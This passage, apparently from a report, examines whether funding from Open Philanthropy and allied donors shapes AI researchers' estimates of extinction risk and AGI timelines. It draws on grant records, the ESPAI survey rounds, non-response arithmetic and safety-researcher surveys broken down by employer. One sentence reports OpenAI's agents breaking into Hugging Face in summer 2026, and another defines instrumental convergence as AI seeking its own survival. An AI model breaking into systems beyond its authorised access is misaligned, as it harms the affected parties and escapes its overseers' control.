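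The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has received far more. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* describes two grants totalling $6,305,675 over three years, which Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* dates to December 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes later funding of $10,080,000, also over three years, partly for research on how to forecast existential risks. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes another $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts, which fits the description of FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Smaller awards for work on a forecasting benchmark, AI danger thresholds and other projects bring the total to at least $18.2 million.

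Grantable's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a profile based on tax filings, puts FRI's 2024 revenue at $3.1 million. The December 2022 award alone averages $2.1 million a year, about two-thirds of that. The ratio is rough because nonprofits may record all of a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, but FRI would clearly count as funded under the coding scheme.

Some of the money has gone to work with less alarming results. Open Philanthropy awarded FRI a $75,000 prize for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* describes a $150,000 Open Philanthropy grant from March 2023 for a project that brought together forecasters who disagreed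 about the risk to find out why.

These organisations would be hard to replace within the field. Epoch AI received $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. The AI Futures Project, which publishes timeline forecasts, received about $2 million through SFF in 2025. ARM Fund's *Noemi Dreksler* records a personal grant of $231,608 that the Long-Term Future Fund's team made in October 2021 for surveys of public and expert opinion on AI.

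Grantees may recognise a grantee organisation that surveys them and know who funds it, while other researchers don't, even if everyone is asked the same questions. A university survey centre with no money from the network would be a better choice for a study of the funding effect.

### What wrong labels do to the gap

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Let F be the average estimate of people who really are funded and U the average of people who really aren't, so that the true gap is F − U. Let P be the share of those labelled funded who are funded, and N the share of those labelled unfunded who are not. Each labelled group is a mixture:

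average of those labelled funded = P × F + (1 − P) × U

average of those labelled unfunded = N × U + (1 − N) × F

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting the terms gives

*observed gap = true gap × (P + N − 1)*

Suppose a study covers 200 safety researchers, of whom 130 have network money and 70 don't. The coder labels 100 of them funded and is right about 90, so P is 0.9. She labels the other 100 unfunded, but 40 of them have network money she couldn't find, so N is 0.6. The formula multiplies the true gap by 0.9 + 0.6 − 1, or 0.5. If funded researchers give an average risk estimate of 20 percent and unfunded ones 10 percent, the labelled groups average 19 and 14 percent, a gap of five points instead of ten.

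When P and N add up to 1, the observed gap is zero whatever the true gap is. When they add up to less than 1, the observed gap has the opposite sign from the true gap. N is probably lower than P among safety researchers, because hidden grants make some funded people look unfunded. Among general machine learning researchers, N would be close to 1 even if the coder missed many grants, because few of these researchers have network money.

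An analyst who knows P and N can divide the observed gap by (P + N − 1) to recover the true one. She could estimate P and N by asking a random sample of respondents, in confidence, where their money comes from. The correction magnifies chance error, so dividing by 0.5 doubles the margin of error, and reversing that takes four times as many respondents. If P is 0.9 but N could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, an observed gap of five points could mean a true gap of 7 to 12.5 points.

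The formula assumes that mislabelled people hold the same views, on average, as others in their true group. This assumption could be wrong if, for example, funders tend to keep grants private when the recipients are political advocates with unusually strong opinions. The formula works for means, including means of log-odds, but not for medians. The corrected figure is still a gap between groups, not the effect of funding.

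### Linking anonymous answers to grants

Comparing the groups requires linking each answer to a funding label without revealing who gave it. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) promised respondents in its introduction that they would be anonymous in the published results and dataset, and named Katja Grace as the person in control of the data. Grace would probably need new consent from the respondents to match their answers to grants. A new survey could ask for this consent at the start.

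The work would need three parties. A coder takes the list of invited researchers, looks up their grants and gives each person a random number and a funding label. She never sees the answers. The survey team collects the answers under those numbers. A data office with no network money then joins the labels to the answers, deletes the numbers and passes the result to the analysts, who never see names. The coder also has to destroy her list of names and numbers, because anyone with both that list and the numbered answers could identify every respondent.

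Precise funding details can identify people even after their names are removed. Probably only one person received $231,608 in October 2021, so a dataset with exact amounts and dates would identify Dreksler to anyone who searched for the figure. An employer's name could also identify someone at a nonprofit with a handful of staff. The analysts should publish only the broad labels and not report on any group smaller than, say, 20 people.

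The data office could further protect respondents by switching the labels of a random tenth of them before publication. No label in the public file would then prove whether a particular person was funded. If the two groups are the same size, switching multiplies the gap between them by 0.8. Because the office knows the rate, readers can undo this by dividing the published gap by 0.8.

Respondents could also report their own funding. This would capture pending applications, training and unpublished grants without anyone having to match names to records. However, some people don't know where their employer's money comes from, and others may prefer not to say. The funding questions should come last, since a researcher who has just named her funder may think of that funder when she estimates the risk.

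## What surveys of general machine learning researchers show

General machine learning researchers, who publish at mainstream AI venues, are the natural comparison group for grantees because most don't work on safety and few have received money from the funding network. The best evidence about their views comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts ran its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042.

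### The December 2024 round

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the same final number. It also calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because 2,778 people took part in the 2023 round.

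The mean answer to the general extinction question was 18.3 percent, and the median was 10 percent. SMARTmania gives the same two figures, rounded. When AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

The median for the general question doubled from 5 percent in October 2023 to 10 percent fourteen months later, but a small shift in opinion was enough to move it between these two popular round numbers. About half of the 2023 respondents answered the general version, and a quarter answered each of the others. With the results weighted accordingly, about 46 or 47 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent in 2023, compared with 51 percent in 2024. The mean also rose only modestly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*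 (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, puts the 2023 mean for the general question at 16.2 percent.

Most respondents worried more about other harms than about extinction. When AI Impacts listed scenarios for the next thirty years, 83 percent said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 percent of powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. 34 percent said a faster global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29 percent chose the current pace, and 34 percent chose a slower one. A larger share, 72 percent, supported more AI safety research.

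Many researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI. AI Impacts found in 2023 that 68 percent of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. A high risk estimate is therefore weak evidence that someone belongs to a movement against AI.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

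Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes its methods in an AI Impacts FAQ that mostly covers the 2023 round. Her team writes individually to every author whose contact details it can find, instead of choosing experts itself or letting people pass the survey around. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team paid respondents $50 and sent an advance notice and many reminders. It tested the questions beforehand by having people explain aloud what they thought each one meant as they took the survey.

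AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents, so it can ask more questions and compare different wordings without making the survey longer. The people who answer any one question are therefore a fair sample of everyone who took the survey, though they may not represent everyone AI Impacts invited.

The wording has stayed nearly the same since 2016, although the list of venues grew from two to six in 2023. These are the results by round:

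| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Median for extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% on the general question |

For the 2022 survey, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 2060 as the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and Portfolio gives 2059. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that also produced a date of 2060. Researchers contacted for the first time in that survey held views similar to those of the 2016 respondents.

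The median HLMI forecast barely moved from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier by October 2023. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys, and progress in AI is the obvious explanation for the shift, though recruiting researchers from more venues may have contributed. If progress is the explanation, timeline estimates can change a great deal among people who have no grant to protect. Risk estimates were steadier. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even as the public argument about extinction grew much louder.

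### Whether worried researchers are more likely to answer

After the 2023 round, Scientific American published criticism of the survey, with objections from the machine learning researchers Thomas Dietterich and Tim van Erven and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell. Critics of the results object that AI Impacts takes money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, that its questions frame AI as a threat to humanity, and that the people who respond may be more worried than those who don't. The last problem, called non-response bias, matters most for using the survey as a baseline. If the survey overstates how worried general researchers are, the gap between them and grantees will look smaller than it is.

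The FAQ shows that few sceptics could have started the survey and left when they saw questions about extinction. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and respondents answered an average of 96 percent of the ordinary questions they saw. Even if the 5 percent who dropped out were the least concerned, and the 5 percent who skipped a later extinction question were the next least concerned, the median would still be 5 percent.

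This reply covers only people who began answering. About 15 percent of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could first view three pages, the third of which mentioned human extinction. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If everyone who left would have given a lower figure, that share would have been 49 percent (0.85 × 58), and the median would have fallen just below 5 percent. This is an extreme assumption, since Grace thinks many of them left before the third page. A much larger group never opened the survey, and their views can't be inferred from the completion rate.

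The vague invitation is a better safeguard against self-selection, because people can't easily stay away from a topic they don't know about. In the Harvard study, people who had come to a public event answered a version of ESPAI's general extinction question, and their mean answer was 50.5 percent even before the event. The study attributes the difference from ESPAI partly to the self-selected audience, but also to changes in the question, the use of answer ranges and the two years between the surveys. If ESPAI had attracted people the way a public event does, its results would probably have been far more alarming.

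Some researchers may still have recognised AI Impacts or guessed the subject. In 2022 Grace varied the affiliations and logos on the invitations, using combinations that included Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts. All the logo combinations drew response rates of 8 to 9 percent before reminders. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she also varied other parts of the invitation. Similar response rates also don't rule out bias, because a MIRI logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics, which would raise the average estimate without changing the response rate. Comparing the answers under each logo, as well as the response rates, would be a better test.

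In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated how much non-response could matter. Roughly 40 percent of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome a 10 percent chance. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, he wrote, the true share might be only 20 percent.

The calculation is easiest in odds. Let k be how many times likelier a worried researcher is to respond than an unworried one. Then

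*true odds of being worried = odds among respondents / k*

In Christiano's example, a share of 40 percent means odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. Dividing the odds by 3 gives 0.22, which is a share of 18 percent, close to his round figure.

Response bias could change the median much more easily than the share of worried researchers. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent, which is 1.38 for every respondent who gave less. If researchers with these higher estimates were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, fewer than half of all researchers would give at least 5 percent, and the true median would be below that. In 2024, 51 percent gave at least 10 percent, so a ratio of only 1.05 would put the true median below 10 percent. Response rates can differ this much between groups. In 2023, for example, women responded at about 66 percent of the overall rate, so men were roughly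 one and a half times as likely as women to take part.

However, only an implausibly strong response bias could explain away the concern entirely. Even if worried researchers were ten times as likely to respond as others, they would still make up 6 percent of all researchers in Christiano's example. The survey is therefore good evidence that a sizeable minority of AI researchers take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence for the exact median.

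### Researchers who have hardly thought about the subject

ESPAI asks respondents how much they have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their answers provide the best reply to the charge of non-response bias. In 2023, AI Impacts looked separately at those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

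Such people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey out of fear for humanity, and most of them probably didn't know Grace's work. The result makes it very hard to argue that committed safety researchers produced the 5 percent median, even though Grace concedes that these researchers are probably more likely to take part.

But researchers can have feelings about AI without having thought much about it. Those who feel vaguely uneasy may find a survey on its future more inviting than those who are sick of hearing about it, and a bias of 1.4 to 1 wouldn't require strong convictions. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and for two of the twelve who did so, their reasons included objections to the likely consequences of such research. These were that it would help campaigns to slow AI down and that it would draw attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve people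 out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such objections are.

The reply also applies only to the median. A few very high estimates can raise a mean, so researchers who compare means would need to repeat the check.

The result raises a different doubt about what the 5 percent represents. If people who have thought about the question for years and people who can't remember thinking about it give similar answers, many respondents may be choosing a small round number that feels reasonable. The typical graduate in the Forecasting Research Institute's percentage experiment also chose 5 percent. Comparing a grantee's estimate with the survey's may therefore mean comparing a considered estimate with a guess made in a few seconds, though this doesn't mean that the survey overstates concern.

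Correcting for differences in response rates wouldn't necessarily make the survey's results less alarming. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did expected HLMI earlier and gave higher risk medians. Weighting them in proportion to their numbers would make the results somewhat more alarming. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they are only about a tenth of the population, so they can't change the totals much.

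Grace points out that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example. This addresses the complaint that the survey is only about doom, but not the complaint that asking for a probability of extinction makes extinction seem reasonable to expect. A survey that gives respondents no list of dangers is a better way to investigate that.

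### AI Impacts' answer on pleasing its funders

Grace agrees that funding is "a reasonable concern in general" but would be surprised if it had affected ESPAI. She says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has had little incentive to please anyone, let alone dishonestly. Much of the money raised for the survey also goes to paying respondents in order to reduce non-response bias. She argues it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing that bias and then feel obliged to the funders to introduce it.

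Easy access to funding is weak evidence that an organisation is independent of its funders. Funding was easy to find because a few like-minded funders wanted surveys of this kind, and most of the recorded grants came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace can't know from her experience whether they would have stayed as generous if the median had been 0.01 percent. An organisation can also depend heavily on its donors even if it has never had to worry about money.

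The payments to respondents are better evidence, because they are expensive and make the results more trustworthy. However, they affect only who takes the survey, and a team that wanted to please a funder could do so more easily through its choice of questions, wording and headline result. Grace also acknowledges that a team that merely wanted to look unbiased might pay respondents too, so she relies on her own observation that the team doesn't think about funders much. She could be honestly mistaken about this, because people are poor judges of their own motives.

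AI Impacts could make a stronger case from the survey's design. It wrote the main questions by 2016 and has hardly changed them since, which leaves little room to adjust later rounds to suit a funder. It randomly assigns respondents different versions of each question and reports the results for all of them, including the full-automation question, which gives much longer timelines than the HLMI question. It publishes the anonymised answers and has released a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code, so outsiders who suspect bias can redo the calculations. Open Philanthropy has also been a large funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, in whose tournament superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI far below the ESPAI median.

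The funders may still have influenced what AI Impacts studies. A funder that considered extinction far-fetched would probably not have paid for four questions about it. Such funder selection can shape a survey programme even if every question is fair. Most respondents have no reason to care who paid for the survey, so any influence on their answers would have to come through the people who designed it. A slanted questionnaire would affect grantees and other researchers alike if both groups answered it.

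### What researchers worry about without prompting

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the respondents worked in industry, academia and government in over 90 countries. Portfolio reports that only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern.

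In its FAQ, AI Impacts compares ESPAI with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, apparently the UCL one, and considers its own methods better. It says that only 4 percent of the people contacted took part, and that O'Donovan and colleagues didn't explain clearly how they had chosen them and left out about 20 percent of completed responses. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, and it has since left out 23 percent of its own 2024 responses, though it gave a reason. The low response rate is still a serious weakness. But if a majority of the people contacted were worried about extinction, they would have had to be more than thirty times less likely to answer than everyone else to make up only 3 percent of respondents.

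Portfolio notes that the two surveys are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a real chance of happening and still worry more about something else. ESPAI respondents were more concerned about false information than about badly aligned AI. Yet the findings are in tension, because someone who firmly believed that AI had a 10 percent chance of ending humanity would presumably name that as their greatest worry, and about half of the ESPAI respondents gave at least 10 percent. Some of them may have been thinking of a distant century, or of disempowerment without deaths. Others may never have relied on their estimate for anything, whereas funded safety researchers have usually built their careers around theirs. If both groups answered an open question as well as a numerical one, the gap between them could be far wider on the open question.

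Tech Brew (2025) gives further figures that seem to come from the UCL survey. Of the researchers, 51 percent agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 24 percent disagreed. The question set no date, so the answers can't be used as timeline estimates. Four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29 percent supported it.

### Forecasting experts and superforecasters

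The Forecasting Research Institute's panel doesn't represent machine learning researchers alone, but it is useful for timelines because the institute gives the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. One question used METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete, where the length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. The groups gave these median dates for an AI model that succeeds at eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time:

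| Group | Median date |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 |
| Experts | 2030 |
| General public | 2037 |

When the survey began, the best model could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. All three groups expected that to reach three to three and a half hours by the end of 2026, so they disagreed mainly about later years.

The median expert gave 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Under the institute's definition, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree it had. A typical expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 was therefore nearer 40 percent than 50. ESPAI's considerably earlier date of 2042 refers to tasks rather than occupations. Its question about occupations gave 2098, though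 it included physical jobs.

The superforecasters were chosen for their record at predicting events, not for work on AI, and they expected faster progress than the experts did. Short timelines are evidently not limited to people whose research depends on the funding network. The institute is itself a large grantee, but its panelists have a reason to be accurate because events will later confirm or refute their forecasts.

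Opinions still vary widely among people who follow AI. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the panel's forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

### The survey on slowing AI down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. This was probably a survey by the online publication Cybernews, whose results match. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. It found that 39.2 percent wanted development to slow down and 15.7 percent wanted a temporary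 pause, a total of 54.9 percent. A quarter wanted to keep the current pace. Playtech mentions no outside funder.

The sample is too small to support the headline. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the true share could be from 45 to 65 percent. Playtech gives no response rate and doesn't explain how Cybernews found its respondents, who included people with only a preprint (a paper that hasn't gone through peer review). Some respondents work on AI alignment, but nobody has reported how many.

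The other answers are less one-sided than the headline result. Nearly two-thirds of respondents thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect to be fairly or very good. Asked to choose the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9 percent picked misuse by people, 28.2 percent structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4 percent AI systems with the wrong goals. 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years.

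The 55 percent in the Cybernews survey is not directly comparable with the 34 percent of ESPAI respondents who preferred a slower pace in December 2024. ESPAI asked which pace would make people most optimistic, while Cybernews asked what should happen, and the two surveys recruited their respondents differently. Between the surveys, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of AI companies began to call for restraint, but the two figures can't establish whether the events of summer 2026 changed researchers' minds. Repeating the ESPAI question would show whether opinion moved.

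### General researchers as a baseline

ESPAI can serve as a baseline largely outside the funding network. In 2023, only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Nearly everyone in the safety community would presumably give that answer, so AI Impacts treats the figure as a rough upper limit on the community's share of the sample.

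A group of that size can't distort the baseline much. Suppose all of these people belonged to the funding network and gave an average risk estimate of 40 percent. The mean for the whole 2023 sample was 16.2 percent, so the others' mean would be (16.2 − 0.103 × 40) / 0.897, or 13.5 percent. Including the network's members would then have raised the baseline by less than three points. The true effect is probably smaller, since many people with a particular interest in the subject have never had a grant.

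The ESPAI baseline may already reflect some of the network's influence, because general researchers read the same news about extinction warnings as everyone else, and some have colleagues who work on safety.

General researchers aren't a neutral baseline either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI experts may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who doubt that potential have less reason to spend their careers on AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Portfolio cites, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. A gap between grantees and general researchers could therefore reflect unusual optimism among general researchers as well as unusual worry among grantees.

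AI Impacts thinks its 2024 baseline sample also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies, which build the most advanced systems, publish less and less at the six venues. The answers date from December 2024, before the incidents and warnings of 2026. If grantees gave higher estimates today, they might only be reacting to news that the ESPAI respondents hadn't seen. A fair comparison would have to survey general researchers again at the same time as the grantees.

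## What AI safety researchers estimate, by funder and employer

AI safety researchers tend to give higher risk estimates than general machine learning researchers and to expect powerful AI sooner. The size of the difference depends heavily on which safety researchers reply. No survey of safety researchers appears to have sorted the answers by funder. The closest substitute is a small 2021 survey whose published answers include respondents' employers where they chose to name them.

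### The field's leaders in 2026

The newest figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading people who work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers. Half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent, and nine people gave 70 percent or more. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median among general researchers in 2023.

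The organisers also asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of AGI, which they defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy. The table compares the results with those of the latest ESPAI round:

| | Summit attendees, February 2026 | General researchers, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk estimate | 25% (before 2100) | 10% (no time limit) |
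| Mean risk estimate | 34% | 18% |
| 50% chance of AI that can do the work | 2033 (over 90% of roles) | 2042 (all tasks) or 2098 (all occupations) |

The median attendee gave higher odds of catastrophe (1 to 3) than the median general researcher (1 to 9), even though the attendees' question had a time limit.

The two groups' timelines differ by either nine years or 65, depending on which ESPAI question is used. The 65-year gap comes from using ESPAI's estimate for occupations, 2098. The Summit's definition closely follows the wording of that question, including the instruction to think about feasibility and not adoption. But the Summit question left out the last tenth of roles, and ESPAI respondents had just been thinking about the jobs that would be hardest to automate. These two differences probably explain much of the gap.

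Attendees who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Squaring it shows that timelines account for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. A funder could therefore attract or produce people with short timelines without much influence on how dangerous they think AI is.

In the online discussion, a critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them influential memos to read and then polled them. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but thought many attendees had answered before they read the memos. Another commenter listed groups whose views differ from the core group's, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development,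 and academic machine learning researchers. More people from MIRI would probably have raised the median and more academics would probably have lowered it, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

Familiarity with the arguments may explain some of the gap between safety researchers and others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78 percent of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Reading the arguments may have made people worry, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read them. A grant could also raise a researcher's risk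 estimate by paying her to read arguments that persuade her, so controlling for familiarity could remove part of the funding effect along with the confound.

### Two surveys nine months apart

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent, and the mean was 23 percent. The median for a catastrophe within 50 years was 5 percent.

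*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a May 2021 survey that got 44 replies from about 117 people. It asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20 percent for humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and 30 percent for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

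The 2020 question also covered misuse of AI and wars that AI made worse. Its median should therefore have been higher than the 30 percent on Bensinger's second question, but it was only a third as high.

Clarke pointed out one possible reason in the discussion of Bensinger's results. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey, and MIRI's staff gave very high estimates. But removing those five lowers Bensinger's mean on the second question only from 40 to 35 percent and leaves the median at 30, so MIRI's larger share can't explain the difference between the medians.

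The answer format is a more promising explanation. Bensinger had respondents write in a number. The 2020 survey had them choose from a list that started at 0.0001 percent and had fourteen options below 10 percent but only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal. The wording may also have contributed, because a future that falls far short of its potential sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, which some people may have taken to mean extinction.

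The surveys also reached different people. Both went to MIRI, FHI at Oxford, CHAI at Berkeley and Open Philanthropy, but Clarke's team added policy centres and smaller research groups, while Bensinger added OpenAI and DeepMind. Bensinger noted that respondents might have known that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high, and that some might have wanted to please him or based their answers partly on his estimate. His response rate was 38 percent, compared with 56 percent in Clarke's earlier survey.

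Nobody has tested how much each factor mattered. But two surveys of overlapping groups gave medians of 10 and 30 percent within nine months, so a gap of that size between one survey of grantees and another of unfunded researchers would be very little evidence that funding affects estimates.

Safety researchers may also feel pressure to sound less worried than they are. One respondent to the 2020 survey wrote that he had felt uneasy about giving his real probabilities because he feared making himself or the community look strange. He recalled putting 65 percent on things he expected respected colleagues to put at 10 percent. He gave his real figures anyway, but if others lowered theirs, the survey understated how worried the field was.

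### Bensinger's answers by employer

Bensinger published a sheet of every answer with the names removed, so anyone can recalculate the results. One person gave ranges instead of single figures, which leaves 43 usable answers:

| Employer named | People | Median, too little safety research | Median, AI not doing what was intended | Range on the second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 66–98% |
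| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% | 42.5% | 6–50% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 26% | 2–30% |
| FHI | 10 | 10% | 15% | 10–56% |
| None given | 16 | 20% | 35% | 3–95% |

On the second question, the lowest answer from MIRI was 66 percent and the highest from FHI was 56. To see how unlikely this would be by chance, imagine shuffling the employer labels among the fifteen answers. The number of ways to choose which five of them get the MIRI label is

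15! / (5! × 10!) = 3,003

and only one of these gives MIRI the five highest. Random labelling would therefore produce this result once in 3,003 times. MIRI's five answers were also higher than those of all 22 people who named a different employer, which would happen by chance once in 80,730 times.

These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because the pattern was noticed only after looking at the data. However, at least one person predicted before seeing the results that MIRI's estimates would be much higher than the others. The groups are also less clearly separated on the first question, where MIRI's lowest answer was 26 percent and two people at FHI answered 48 and 50 percent.

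The calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't identify the cause. One possible cause is the kind of work respondents did. Across the whole sheet, the median on the second question was 35 percent among people who did only technical safety research and 16.5 percent among those who did only governance or strategy. All five MIRI respondents did technical research, compared with three of the ten at FHI. The three at FHI gave 10, 40 and 56 percent, so MIRI's answers were still higher, but randomly assigning the eight answers to the two employers would produce that result once in 56 times.

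Non-response is harder to deal with. Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and only five respondents named it as their employer. Some of the others may have responded without naming an employer, and a low answer from even one of them would break the perfect separation. The five may also have been the most worried of the 17.

Small groups can also make a difference look much larger than it is. Open Philanthropy's median was almost three times that of its grantee, FHI, but it came from only four answers: 6, 35, 50 and 50 percent. If one of the people who answered 50 had not replied, the median would have been 35 instead of 42.5. When each of these four answers is paired with each of FHI's ten, the Open Philanthropy answer is higher in 22 of the 40 pairs, counting ties as half. That is 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if neither group tended to be more worried than the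 other.

Some of the spread comes from how people read the question. An Open Philanthropy employee who gave 50 percent included futures in which human preferences were too inconsistent for any good outcome to be possible. An FHI employee who also gave 50 percent wrote that a narrower reading would lower the answer to about 15 percent.

### Two grantees with different views

MIRI and FHI had both received money from Open Philanthropy, though FHI's staff may no longer have been on a grant in 2021. If both were still grantees, the difference between their views would have to come from something other than which funder they had, such as the people each hired, the arguments their staff discussed or how much each depended on the funder.

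The funding may still have affected the estimates. If Open Philanthropy's money had raised them by ten points at both organisations, the gap between the two would be the same. The money could also have narrowed a gap that was once larger.

The contrast does show that an average for "grantees" can depend heavily on which organisations are sampled. FHI's median was 15 percent, but the median of the ten FHI and five MIRI answers together is 50 percent. Suppose an analyst treated the six OpenAI respondents, whose median was 26 percent, as an unfunded comparison group. Grantees recruited only at FHI would look less worried than that group, while grantees recruited only at MIRI would look far more worried. Any survey of grantees therefore needs to sample many organisations and report results for each.

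OpenAI had taken Open Philanthropy's money in earlier years, so it isn't a clean comparison group. DeepMind would have been a better one, but no respondent named it as an employer. The sheet therefore has no group that an analyst could confidently call unfunded.

The range of answers within Open Philanthropy also complicates the charge of pressure. One of its four respondents answered 6 percent and two answered 50, so a MIRI employee who wanted to please the funder would have had to choose which answer to match. None of the four came close to MIRI's median. A fuller test would check whether grantees' estimates cluster around those of the staff who decide on their grants.

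### The funder's timelines

Both surveys published risk estimates but no timelines. Some critics within the field complained that Open Philanthropy expected powerful AI too late. One claim is that its timelines were two to three times longer than those of safety researchers.

The funder's best-known forecast was a 2020 report by Ajya Cotra, one of its analysts. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and arrived at a median date of about 2050, then 30 years away. If the claim about the ratio is right, safety researchers at the time expected such AI in 10 to 15 years, between 2030 and 2035. No survey from 2020 or 2021 discussed here can confirm this. The Summit attendees' median of 2033 falls in that range, but they gave it in 2026, after years of rapid progress.

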